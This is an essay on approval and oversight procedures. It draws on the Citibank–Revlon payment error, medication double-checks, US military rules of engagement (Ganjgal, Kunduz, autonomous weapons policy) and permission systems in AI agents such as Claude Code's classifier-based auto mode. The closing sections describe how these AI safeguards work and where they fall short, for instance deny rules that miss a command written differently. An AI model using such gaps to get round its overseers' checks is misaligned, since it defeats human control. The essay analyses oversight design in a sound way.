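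Citibank's software, Flexcube, made this awkward. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" that kept the money in the bank. Flexcube normally sent payments out of the bank, so staff had to override the default. According to Citibank's manual, this required setting three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, to the wash account.

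Citibank did not rely on one person to get this right. Its "six-eye" procedure required three:

- The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, entered the payment. He worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor.
- The checker, Arokia Raj, reviewed what Ravi had entered. He was a team manager at Wipro.
- The approver, Vincent Fratta, gave the final approval. He was a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware.

All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. Ravi set it but not the other two fields. At 5:45 p.m. he asked Raj for approval and explained that the principal was going to the wash account. Raj agreed and emailed Fratta the same explanation. Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

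When Raj took the last steps to release the payment, a warning appeared that read "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether he wanted to continue. It did not show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. Raj expected $7.8 million to leave the bank, so the warning seemed to describe what he wanted, and he clicked "YES". Most Flexcube payments went to outsiders, so staff had presumably seen similar warnings many times. People learn to click through such warnings, as users of AI agents may do with permission prompts.

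Shortly before 7 p.m., Ravi sent Raj screenshots that listed $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid". Ravi saw nothing wrong, because he thought the principal had gone into the wash account.

Raj discovered the mistake at about nine the next morning, while comparing the previous day's expected payments with those actually made. The team first blamed the software. Fratta emailed colleagues under the subject "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work", and learned later that day that they had missed two fields. At about 2:25 p.m. Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal.

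### Two years to get the money back

The $894 million was Citibank's own money, not Revlon's. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten others, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. Revlon was in such trouble that its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, yet the clients of these ten had unexpectedly been repaid in full.

Citibank sued, and in 2021 Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment, but a creditor may keep one that pays a debt it is owed if it does not know of the mistake. The state's highest court applied this exception in 1991 in *Banque Worms*, after a bank accidentally repaid nearly $2 million of a client's debt. Furman thought it also covered Revlon's lenders, because each had received exactly the principal and interest it was owed and, in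 his view, none had reason to know of Citibank's mistake when the money arrived.

In September 2022 the Second Circuit threw out that judgment because the lenders were not yet entitled to the money. The debt in *Banque Worms* had been due, while Revlon's was not due for another three years. The court also found that the lenders had enough warning to make a sensible person ask questions, since Revlon appeared insolvent and they had not received the advance notice that the loan agreement required for any early repayment.

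A few people on the receiving side had wondered about the payment. An administrator for one of the ten managers was surprised by a full repayment that the accompanying statement did not mention. Someone at another manager wrote, "Could this be a mistake?" But none of the ten called Citibank or Revlon. Four of them did check whether the money had reached their clients and whether the sums matched the debt. The sums matched to the penny, and Furman counted these checks as a reasonable inquiry. They were a poor test for a mistake, because an accidental repayment of the whole loan would also match.

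Citibank won because the loan was not due and the lenders should have been suspicious. Both reasons were unrelated to the bank's approval procedure. If Revlon had been solvent and its loan due that week, Citibank might never have recovered the $500 million.

### Three people and one belief

Raj and Fratta each reviewed the payment and could have stopped it, but they checked Ravi's work against a rule they had misunderstood. They believed that setting one field would send the principal to the wash account, and Ravi had set that field. A fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too.

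Suppose that makers commit 1,000 errors and that each reviewer misses one error in ten. One reviewer then misses 100, and two reviewers who err independently miss only 10. But if 20 of the 1,000 errors come from a misunderstanding that everybody in the department shares, two reviewers will miss all 20 and about 10 of the rest. A third reviewer reduces the total from about 30 to about 21, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 20. The real proportion of shared errors is unknown, but it could easily be higher than 2% in a team that trains together and copies old transactions.

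A person from another department would have helped only if he or she knew about the three fields or had different information. Raj himself found the mistake within hours, once he was looking at the money that had left the bank instead of the boxes on the form. He knew no more about Flexcube on Wednesday morning than on Tuesday evening, so he must have found the mistake because he was looking at different information.

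Citibank could have made that comparison before the payment. Revlon had sent about $7.8 million to cover the interest, so an approver could have checked the outgoing amount against that figure. A warning that "$902 million" was going to outside accounts would have made the discrepancy hard to miss. Someone convinced that the payment was correct might still have explained the discrepancy away, as Ravi did with the screenshots, but the final warning Raj saw didn't show one.

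Banks sometimes have a second person re-enter a payment without seeing the first version, and the computer compares the two. This is a good way to catch a misplaced zero. It would not have prevented Citibank's error, because Raj would have set the same single field as Ravi. Two people doing the same task can make the same mistake, so for a very large payment it is worth having one person check the instructions and another check where the money will end up.

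The maker's explanation can also weaken the check by giving the approver the answer. Raj told Fratta by email that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and Fratta repeated the claim almost word for word in his reply. If Raj had instead asked him how much money would leave the bank, Fratta would have had to work it out.

### How often second checks catch errors

Researchers have measured the effect of a second check in hospitals, where two nurses often verify a drug and its dose before one gives it to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied children's wards. They watched 298 nurses treat more than 1,500 patients, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary by PCHSS, Westbrook's research center. Most double checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already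 knew the first one's answer. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a check by one nurse.

Raj's note to Fratta was a primed check in this sense. The study gives good reason to doubt such checks, since it is based on direct observation of nurses rather than reports or records. It provides much less evidence about independent checks, which are harder to find on a busy ward.

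Other studies are more favorable, though the effects are small or uncertain. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. The second check prevented a little under 30 percent of the errors, or about one per 1,160 medications. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients. The same reduction could matter to a bank if the error prevented were a payment of $894 million.

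A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. But it examined errors that had already occurred, so it cannot show how many double-checking prevented. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases for better evidence. According to PSNet, a US patient safety site, only one high-quality study in their review found that double-checking reduced errors, and none found a difference in harm to patients.

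One explanation is that people often skip the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to spot planted errors while preparing an opioid, the typical participant completed one of the seven steps of the double check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent completed any of the other steps. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the check, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, a belief that the check is unnecessary and the lack of a second nurse. Jim Payne gave his bank much the same reason as the last of these. The review also warns that a record of a completed check does not show that anybody checked independently.

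People may also try less hard when they know somebody else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation experiments in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant, people verified fewer of an automated system's decisions when they had a partner. In one of these experiments, two partners together verified only about as many decisions as one person working alone. The partners worked side by side, whereas a bank's approvers act one after the other, and an approver who knows hers is the last check may be more careful. But a maker who expects two reviews might be less careful, and a checker might leave the hard questions to the approver.

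None of these studies measured payments, and a bank has some advantages over a hospital ward. Its software can block a payment until there is a second login, so nobody can skip the approval, though they can still approve without thinking. Unlike treatment for a patient in pain, a payment can also often wait an hour for a second person.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, accepts that good studies are scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues for using such checks judiciously. A bank might require a quick second login for routine payments, which is enough to stop a thief with one password, and a slower review for the few payments that could do serious damage. The approver of a large payment would work out from the original instructions how much should leave the bank and who should receive it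 before seeing the maker's entry. On August 11, 2020, Fratta would have arrived at $7.8 million this way, but he would still have needed a screen that showed him the $902 million.

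## Military rules of engagement and approvals kept at higher command

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, and on whose authority, members of the armed forces may use force. They are meant to let soldiers under fire shoot back without an hour's delay that would often be acceptable for a bank payment, while keeping a lieutenant from starting a war or shelling a hospital.

US forces abroad start from the Standing Rules of Engagement. The Secretary of Defense approves them, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issued the present edition in June 2005 as instruction 3121.01B. Much of it is secret, but *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, reprints many of the unclassified parts. In March 2026 an article on Military.com, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*, still treated the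 2005 instruction as the backbone of US practice. (ROE is the usual abbreviation.)

According to the handbook, rules of engagement serve to pass guidance on the use of force from the President and the Secretary down to deployed units, control the change from peace to combat, and help commanders plan. The rules are often stricter than the law of war. A government may forbid an attack on a lawful target because it fears escalation or world opinion, so commanders cannot infer the limits from the law alone.

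### Self-defense needs no permission

The standing rules separate self-defense from force used to accomplish a mission. A unit commander always has the right and obligation to defend the unit and other US forces nearby. No superior can take this away, and the commander does not need permission first.

US forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack on them or the use of force to stop them from doing their job. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent force. Suppose a car drives quickly toward a checkpoint. The driver may be a bomber or may be late for work. Soldiers can use signs, loudspeakers, barriers and warning shots to find out more. If the driver accelerates past all of them, that is better evidence of an attack than speed alone.

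Troops of any rank may judge whether an attack is imminent from the facts they know at the time, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. They should give a warning if time allows. They may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than they need to respond decisively.

A commander can restrict self-defense by individual members of the unit, for example by ordering them to hold fire until told otherwise. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorize the defense of foreign troops or civilians. A sergeant may therefore protect a nearby American platoon without asking, but needs approval from one of them, normally given in advance, to protect an allied militia.

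Superiors may restrict the use of force to accomplish a mission, as opposed to self-defense, for political, military or legal reasons. An attack on an enemy camp that poses no immediate threat, for example, can wait. Superiors can also widen the use of force. Once the proper authority declares a group hostile, US troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or too sick or badly wounded to fight. Few people have the power to make this declaration because it replaces a separate judgment about each fighter's behavior.

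Self-defense therefore works as an emergency exception to every other limit in the rules. Invoking it causes no delay, but the people who rely on it also decide whether it applies. Delaware's courts faced the same difficulty with directors who could skip a shareholder vote by judging their own company to be failing. The difficulty is worse in military self-defense because the facts may be only seconds old and nobody can reverse the result. The handbook acknowledges that the line between defending a unit and carrying out its mission is not always clear.

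### Supplemental measures

Commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission through numbered supplemental measures, which either permit a restricted weapon or tactic or restrict one that is normally allowed. A measure's number indicates who may put it into effect.

| Measures | Who decides | Position if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Forbidden until approved |
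| 100–199 | A combatant commander, the officer in charge of all US forces in a region or for a worldwide function | Forbidden until approved |
| 200 and above | Lower commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | Allowed until somebody restricts it |

A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic without asking, unless it is on the reserved part of the list or a superior has restricted it. Most of the entries are in the secret enclosures, so outsiders cannot check how much is reserved in the top two rows.

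Suppose a combatant commander's rules allow unobserved indirect fire, which is artillery fire at a place that nobody on the American side can see. The commander of a task force in a crowded province thinks this too dangerous and adds a measure forbidding it. Everyone below the task force must then obey the stricter rule, which subordinates may tighten but not loosen.

When a commander tightens rules that the Secretary has approved, the Secretary must be told as soon as practicable. A company's finance director would not expect a report each time a manager decided to spend less than the limit. But excessive caution in combat can lose a battle or get soldiers killed, and the Secretary needs to know when a subordinate general has taken away authority the Secretary believes troops have.

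A commander at any level who needs more authority may send a request up the chain of command. A planning group that includes operations staff and a lawyer drafts the request in a set format and explains why the existing rules do not fit, perhaps because the unit has a mission that the original planners could not have foreseen. The request passes through each headquarters, any of which can refuse it, until it reaches someone with the power to grant it.

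*Rules of Engagement* advises lawyers to be especially careful about requesting anything that the President or the Secretary must approve, because senior people have already thought about those items and rarely change their minds. It also suggests keeping in close contact with lawyers at higher headquarters and checking with them before making a request. They sometimes reply that the unit already has the authority it wants, which avoids a refusal but also shows that the unit had been holding back unnecessarily.

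This procedure suits a battalion that will need a particular weapon next month, but it is too slow for a patrol that needs one now, a case the drafters meant self-defense to cover. Inside the United States, where troops mainly help civilian authorities or guard bases, a separate set of rules usually applies. Those rules reverse the default by requiring the Secretary's permission for any weapon or tactic they do not approve.

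### Civilians and protected places

Some strikes need a higher commander's approval because of what is at or near the target. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out one procedure for places that forces should not attack at all and another for civilians and buildings that an attack on another target might harm.

The first procedure produces a no-strike list. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency keep records of religious, cultural, educational, diplomatic and humanitarian sites, and the agency's medical intelligence center does the same for hospitals and clinics. The combatant commander for the region approves the list and should put one person in charge of managing it. Every list must be in the same central database. A site can lose its protection, for instance if fighters use a school as a firing position. The instruction has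 a process for changing a site's status, intended to ensure that someone makes the decision deliberately, with the site's file at hand.

The second procedure, collateral damage estimation, has five levels:

1. **Initial analysis.** The analyst looks for civilian buildings and other protected objects within the area that the available weapons could affect.
2. **General analysis for precision-guided munitions.** Guided weapons are more accurate, so the analyst can use a smaller area.
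3. **Weaponeering analysis.** The analyst considers particular combinations of warhead and fuze.
4. **Refined analysis.** The estimate takes in finer details, such as a wall that would absorb part of the blast.
5. **Casualty analysis.** If people are still at risk, the analyst uses tables of population density to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

Suppose a rocket launcher stands 90 meters from an apartment block. A large bomb might damage the block, but a small guided one might be dangerous only within 40 meters, so the analyst can recommend the small bomb and end the assessment. If the launcher is 15 meters from the block, even the smallest available weapon might endanger it, and the analyst would then have to estimate how many residents are at home at that hour.

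The estimate helps determine who decides. The 2009 edition of the instruction reduced the method to five questions for a commander, the last of which was whether the expected harm was excessive and whether the rules of engagement required a decision at a higher level. Those rules differ between campaigns, and the military usually keeps the thresholds secret, but one became public. Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all.

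The record doesn't show that the approval was worthless, because, as with shareholder votes, it leaves out the proposals that people dropped beforehand. An analyst who first estimates 34 deaths has a reason to look for a smaller bomb or a quieter hour, which is what a threshold should encourage, but also has a reason to lower the estimate to 30 without changing the plan. A count of approvals can't show which of these happened.

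Expected deaths are in one respect a better trigger for higher approval than a money limit, because they measure the harm that worries the principal and not just the size of the act. But the side that wants to strike has to estimate them beforehand, and nobody can look up the number of people asleep in a building as they can the price on a contract.

### Ganjgal, 2009

On September 8, 2009, a small team of American advisers and several dozen Afghan soldiers and border police walked toward Ganjgal, a village in eastern Afghanistan, to meet its elders. Insurgents attacked them at dawn from three sides. The advisers shot back, which they could do without anyone's permission, and radioed for artillery and helicopters.

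The right of self-defense did not help troops much when they needed artillery. They could fire their own rifles, but other people controlled the artillery, and officers in an Army battalion's operations center, who could not see the valley, had to clear each request. Two months earlier, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, had told leaders to limit the use of firepower where it was likely to harm civilians, especially air strikes on homes. The published part of his directive still allowed commanders to protect their troops in self-defense if they had no other option.

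The operations center delayed or refused much of the artillery the advisers asked for, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Three Marines and a Navy medic died in the valley, along with several of the Afghans. An Army sergeant died of his wounds a month later.

The military released a summary of its investigation in February 2010. The investigators found that poor leadership in the operations center had contributed directly to the deaths. The battalion's senior leaders were absent from the center during the fight. The officers on duty did not understand how serious the fight was, failed to get effective support to the patrol and did not properly alert higher headquarters. Two officers received reprimands.

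The findings on Ganjgal support a narrower conclusion than the common claim that the rules of engagement were too strict. McChrystal's directive had an exception that seems to fit the patrol's situation exactly, and the investigators mainly blamed the people who were supposed to be running the center. But the way the Army had divided authority made their failure much more damaging. The advisers knew where the enemy was but could not order the guns to fire, while the officers who could give that order knew much less and had more to fear from approving fire than from delaying it. An officer who clears a shell that hits a family has plainly done something wrong, but the harm caused by asking for more information is harder to trace to anyone, at least until the patrol's dead are brought back.

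A different default might have helped. The rules could have required the center to grant any request from a unit in contact with the enemy unless it knew of a specific reason to refuse, such as a confirmed civilian position, and to refer any refusal immediately to a senior commander. Approval by a distant officer also requires a rule for what happens when that officer is away. At Ganjgal, this was probably more important than the limit on how many civilians a strike could endanger.

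The danger of such a default is that the person asking for fire may be wrong about the target.

### Kunduz, 2015

Six years later, US and Afghan forces were trying to retake the city of Kunduz from the Taliban. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a trauma hospital there and had given its coordinates to the US military. The hospital was on the no-strike list. In the early hours of October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, a large plane that circles its target and fires cannon from its side, attacked the hospital for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

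General John Campbell, by then the commander in Afghanistan, summarized the military's investigation that November, and US Central Command published a redacted report the following April. They describe several failures in a row:

- The crew took off early on short notice, without the usual briefing and without the no-strike information that would have identified the hospital.
- Equipment on the aircraft failed, so the crew could not send video or receive electronic messages.
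- The crew believed that somebody had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit, about eight miles away, which made some of the targeting systems less accurate.
- The intended target was an intelligence building that the Taliban had captured. When the crew entered its coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that fitted the description from the ground. They settled on the hospital.
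- When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the system pointed at the correct building. The crew trusted the description instead.

The crew saw no hostile activity at the hospital. The American ground commander, who could not see the building, cleared them to fire.

One more check could have prevented the strike. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the building's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Headquarters had a no-strike list that included the building, but nobody noticed the match. Campbell said that people there also believed the troops on the ground needed immediate protection.

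The list had not reached the aircraft, and nothing forced the people at headquarters who had it to use it. Unlike a payment in a bank's queue, the attack did not have to wait. The crew told headquarters what they were about to do and then did it, so silence had the same effect as approval. One minute gives a person very little time to search a list, but a computer can compare one pair of coordinates with a few thousand others in less than a second, and it could have sounded an alarm at Bagram even with the aircraft's data link down.

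MSF called Bagram at about 2:20 a.m., twelve minutes after the firing started. Headquarters did not realize what was happening until 2:37, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing. MSF had information the approvers lacked and was able to reach them, but they had no quick procedure for acting on what it told them.

Central Command concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the attack a war crime, because those involved had not known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments, and none faced a criminal trial. MSF called this inadequate and had asked for an independent inquiry because the military was judging itself. The published account is more believable for being detailed and unflattering to the military, but outsiders cannot see what was redacted.

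At Ganjgal, the people who controlled the guns withheld permission to fire despite a real emergency. At Kunduz, people were less likely to check because they believed there was an emergency. In both cases, the person deciding whether to give permission could not see the target, and better information would have helped more than moving the decision to a higher or lower rank.

### Are the rules too tight or too loose?

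In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016), Gary Corn, an Army colonel and military lawyer, argues that the self-defense rules rest on the wrong legal foundation. He traces them to Cold War guidance for naval forces. An attack on a warship can reasonably count as an attack on the United States, so the drafters borrowed the "inherent right" of self-defense that the United Nations Charter gives to countries. The rules then applied the same idea to small units and individual soldiers, even though a platoon that drives bandits away from a food depot is not defending the nation.

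Corn thinks this has had two bad effects. First, as the US government took a broader view of when a country may strike first, the rules for a squad at a roadblock grew broader too. In Iraq and Afghanistan, this blurred the line between answering a threat and planning an attack. Second, many soldiers came to believe they had a personal right of self-preservation that no order could limit. Corn argues that soldiers use force as agents of the state, so they have only the authority the state gives them.

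Michael Behenna, an Army lieutenant in Iraq, had orders to take a detainee home and release him. Instead he drove the man to a remote place in the desert, stripped him, pointed a pistol at him and threatened to kill him if he did not answer questions. Behenna shot him dead and later testified that the man had thrown a piece of concrete and reached for the gun. A court-martial convicted Behenna in 2009. The highest military appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that a person who unlawfully threatens somebody with deadly force cannot claim self-defense when the victim resists.

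Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the result. They argued that a soldier in a combat zone should not automatically lose the right to self-defense because his conduct was unauthorized, and that a battlefield is nothing like a bar fight at home. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and President Trump pardoned Behenna in 2019.

The retired officers were right that combat is different, and Corn agrees that courts should give this great weight. Their broader claim is harder to accept, because the emergency exception has no limits if an agent can exceed his authority, create the danger himself and then rely on the exception. Corn's larger point also matters for ordinary missions, where a planned strike may need a general's approval and a casualty estimate, while a strike that somebody labels self-defense may need neither. People under pressure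 will use that label more often if it is defined broadly. But Corn acknowledges that under a narrower definition, soldiers who are unsure of their authority may hesitate and die.

At a briefing on March 2, 2026, about the US operation against Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" and "no politically correct wars". Human Rights Watch responded the same day that such language could seem to play down the legal limits that protect civilians.

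Hegseth did not name the "stupid" rules, so his remark is hard to judge. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* reads it charitably, as an objection to rules that lawyers have made so complicated that troops freeze. Soldiers do complain that rules change often and that nobody explains them well. Clearer drafting and better training would meet that complaint without removing any limits. Those who drafted the standing rules had much the same worry and wanted commanders to have "maximum flexibility" and no hesitation about whether to use force.

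The best evidence for tight rules comes from Afghanistan, where later military analysis linked McChrystal's directive and related orders to a fall in civilian deaths from air power. The military had practical reasons to want this, because civilian deaths drove away informants and helped the Taliban recruit. But the analysis only compares the periods before and after the orders, and commanders changed much else in 2009. It is also easier to count the civilians spared than the soldiers who died waiting for support. Accepting more risk to soldiers to protect civilians is easier to justify when the strategy is to win over villagers than in a short air war. The right amount of restriction therefore probably differs between the two, though in either case lieutenants still need to be told in advance which buildings are hospitals.

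### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon may fire without a person choosing the target at that moment, so the question of approval arises earlier. US policy is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced a 2012 version in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them.

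The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper for a United Nations meeting, the US government explained that it wanted people involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but did not require them to control it manually. A commander might therefore send an autonomous drone to destroy tanks in a particular valley for two hours without approving the individual attacks.

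Senior US defense officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless it falls into an exempt class. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Officials give this approval once for a kind of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. Each use then depends on the commanders and operators, who must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023).

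DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several exemptions from senior review. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against a sudden or very large attack. Others cover weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or drones already on operations. These weapons mostly shoot at objects such as incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The exemptions extend the logic of self-defense to machines, but with narrower conditions, and a missile in flight is a much clearer trigger than a driver who may have hostile intent.

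The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records a new provision on notifying lawmakers of these waivers. Notification cannot stop a weapon, but it makes it harder for waivers to become routine.

The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated its latest update to January 2023. On June 5, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version and required annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and no replacement seems to have become public by early December, so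 the 2023 text is the best available guide to current policy.

In a letter requesting answers by June 26, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste, asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that enemies might deliberately trigger accidents in systems that the military had fielded too quickly. Yearly reviews make sense because a definition from 2012 can become outdated, as can the terms in a company's schedule of reserved matters. But NSPM-11 also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and people in a hurry can see senior review as one of those barriers.

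CSIS is more concerned about what counts as a weapon. Officials tend to apply the definition to the drone or missile that does the damage. But if a program combines reports from many sensors, picks a target and sends the nearest drone to hit it, a review of the drone would miss the software that made the decision. CSIS wants the definition to cover any system whose choices can lead to an attack without further human intervention. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid review by moving the choice of target out of the drone and into separate software. Just Security prefers modest changes, and complains that people already use several terms for autonomous weapons interchangeably.

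The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The committee's draft, finished on June 10, would make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The House committee's version mostly leaves such details to the Pentagon.

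The Senate draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and no official could approve an exception. It would still allow AI to help choose the targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. A president who has ten minutes to approve or reject a list of targets depends heavily on the person or AI system that drew it up.

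## Approval prompts in present AI agents

The makers of AI agents must decide which actions require a person's approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, uses most of the current methods. It writes and changes software on a user's computer. It can also run commands, so a mistake may erase files or interrupt a service that customers are using.

### From single prompts to automated review

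Anthropic lets users choose among several permission modes and switch between them in the middle of a task.

| Mode | What Claude Code does | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Stops before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network | The user, one action at a time |
| Accept edits | Changes, moves and deletes files in the project folder without asking, but still asks about most other commands | The user, for the rest |
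| Plan | Studies the project and writes a proposal, and normally changes nothing until the user approves it | The user, for the whole plan |
| Auto | Sends riskier actions to a second AI model, called the classifier, before they run | The classifier |
| Don't ask | Refuses everything that would otherwise need a prompt | Whoever wrote the list of allowed actions |
| Bypass | Runs nearly everything | Nobody |

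Suppose a user wants to move a shop's website to a new payment system. In manual mode she might see eighty prompts, each showing an exact command but little about its purpose. In plan mode she reads a proposal for the whole job, which she can approve, edit herself or send back for changes. Once she approves it, she can review every edit the agent makes or let the agent continue in auto mode. If she chooses auto mode, her approval works much like an express grant, because she authorizes a course of work before she sees the individual commands.

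Users and companies can also write rules that allow an action, require a prompt for it or deny it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, and they apply even in bypass mode. Anthropic says the program enforces all the rules regardless of what the model tries to do. But the rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written a different way.

In auto mode, an action goes through up to four steps:

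1. The program applies the user's own rules.
2. It lets through most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder.
3. The classifier compares anything else with a list of blocked actions, a list of exceptions and the user's instructions.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the model usually receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

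If the classifier gives no answer, the action does not run. At Kunduz, by contrast, the gunship crew fired when headquarters said nothing.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the model's explanations of those commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this prevents the model from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. Citibank's approver received an explanation by email, so he had no such protection.

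### Naming the act

Most actions on Anthropic's default list for the classifier are hard to undo or affect other people. They include changing production systems (the ones customers use), mass-deleting files in cloud storage and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The list also addresses two older concerns about delegation by barring Claude Code from approving its own proposed changes to a project and from launching another AI agent that runs without approval or isolation.

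A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by giving specific permission. Programmers sometimes "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push. Similarly, authority over "all acts" does not let the nephew give away a painting. Even "you can force-push" is too vague, because the user must also say which branch (line of work) to overwrite. The permission covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one.

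Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a stricter category of actions, the "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve, even when the user asks. The built-in example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can still run the command herself or leave auto mode, so a hard deny is closer to a rule requiring fresh consent than to an absolute ban, such as the ban on making another person's will. A company that wants an absolute ban has to write a deny rule in settings that its employees cannot change.

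A developer can add an exception that overrides one of the company's ordinary blocks, so Anthropic warns that the list of blocks is not "a hard policy boundary". Moonpig's board avoided the same weakness by keeping for itself the power to change its managers' limits. Claude Code does ignore classifier settings stored in the project's own folder, since otherwise anyone who contributed files could loosen the rules.

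A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by writing "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier enforces it until the user lifts it. But the program shortens long conversations to save space and may drop the message containing the limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the limit has to hold.

### Purchases, messages and deletions

OpenAI reserves similar actions in ChatGPT. When a user connects an app such as email, she may be able to choose among four levels of permission, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can always ask, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include:

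- sending an email, message or invitation
- creating, editing or deleting a file or record
- making a purchase or other financial transaction
- changing security or sharing settings
- sharing sensitive personal information

OpenAI lists these actions by kind and gives no dollar threshold. A $4 purchase and a $4,000 one are both on the list, which prevents an agent from avoiding approval by splitting a large purchase into small ones, but may produce many prompts about trivial sums. Some personal users can click "Always allow", which replaces approval of each action with a standing permission. OpenAI does not offer that button for actions that need additional safety review, and it may refuse some sensitive actions without asking anyone.

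ChatGPT Work, which replaced the retired product described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, can also use websites through a remote browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT Work should ask before taking an action that may be hard to undo or may create a financial, legal or other commitment. At launch, it could not sign in to websites or complete payments. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a later version that can return to sites where the user has signed in. Consequential actions on a site need separate confirmation, even when the user has already given permission to use the site.

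OpenAI has also banned some actions outright. Its earlier browsing agent, Operator, had to ask before making payments, sending emails or deleting calendar events, but the *Operator System Card* records that it could not trade stocks even with the user's consent.

OpenAI gives similar advice to developers who build their own AI agents. It tells them to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and data transmission, which includes typing sensitive information into a form. It adds that text on a web page cannot grant permission, just as a seller cannot authorize the buyer's agent to spend more.

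### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a step

These documents describe when an AI agent should ask for approval, but the protection also depends on how people answer. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts for single actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented.

Most of the actions were probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too, so the 97 percent figure does not prove carelessness. The figure for plans is also less striking than it looks, because a plan contains many steps and a user may reject it over one of them. If she had an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, she would reject a 16-step plan about 39 percent of the time without paying any more attention to it. Rejecting a plan also loses little, since no work has begun.

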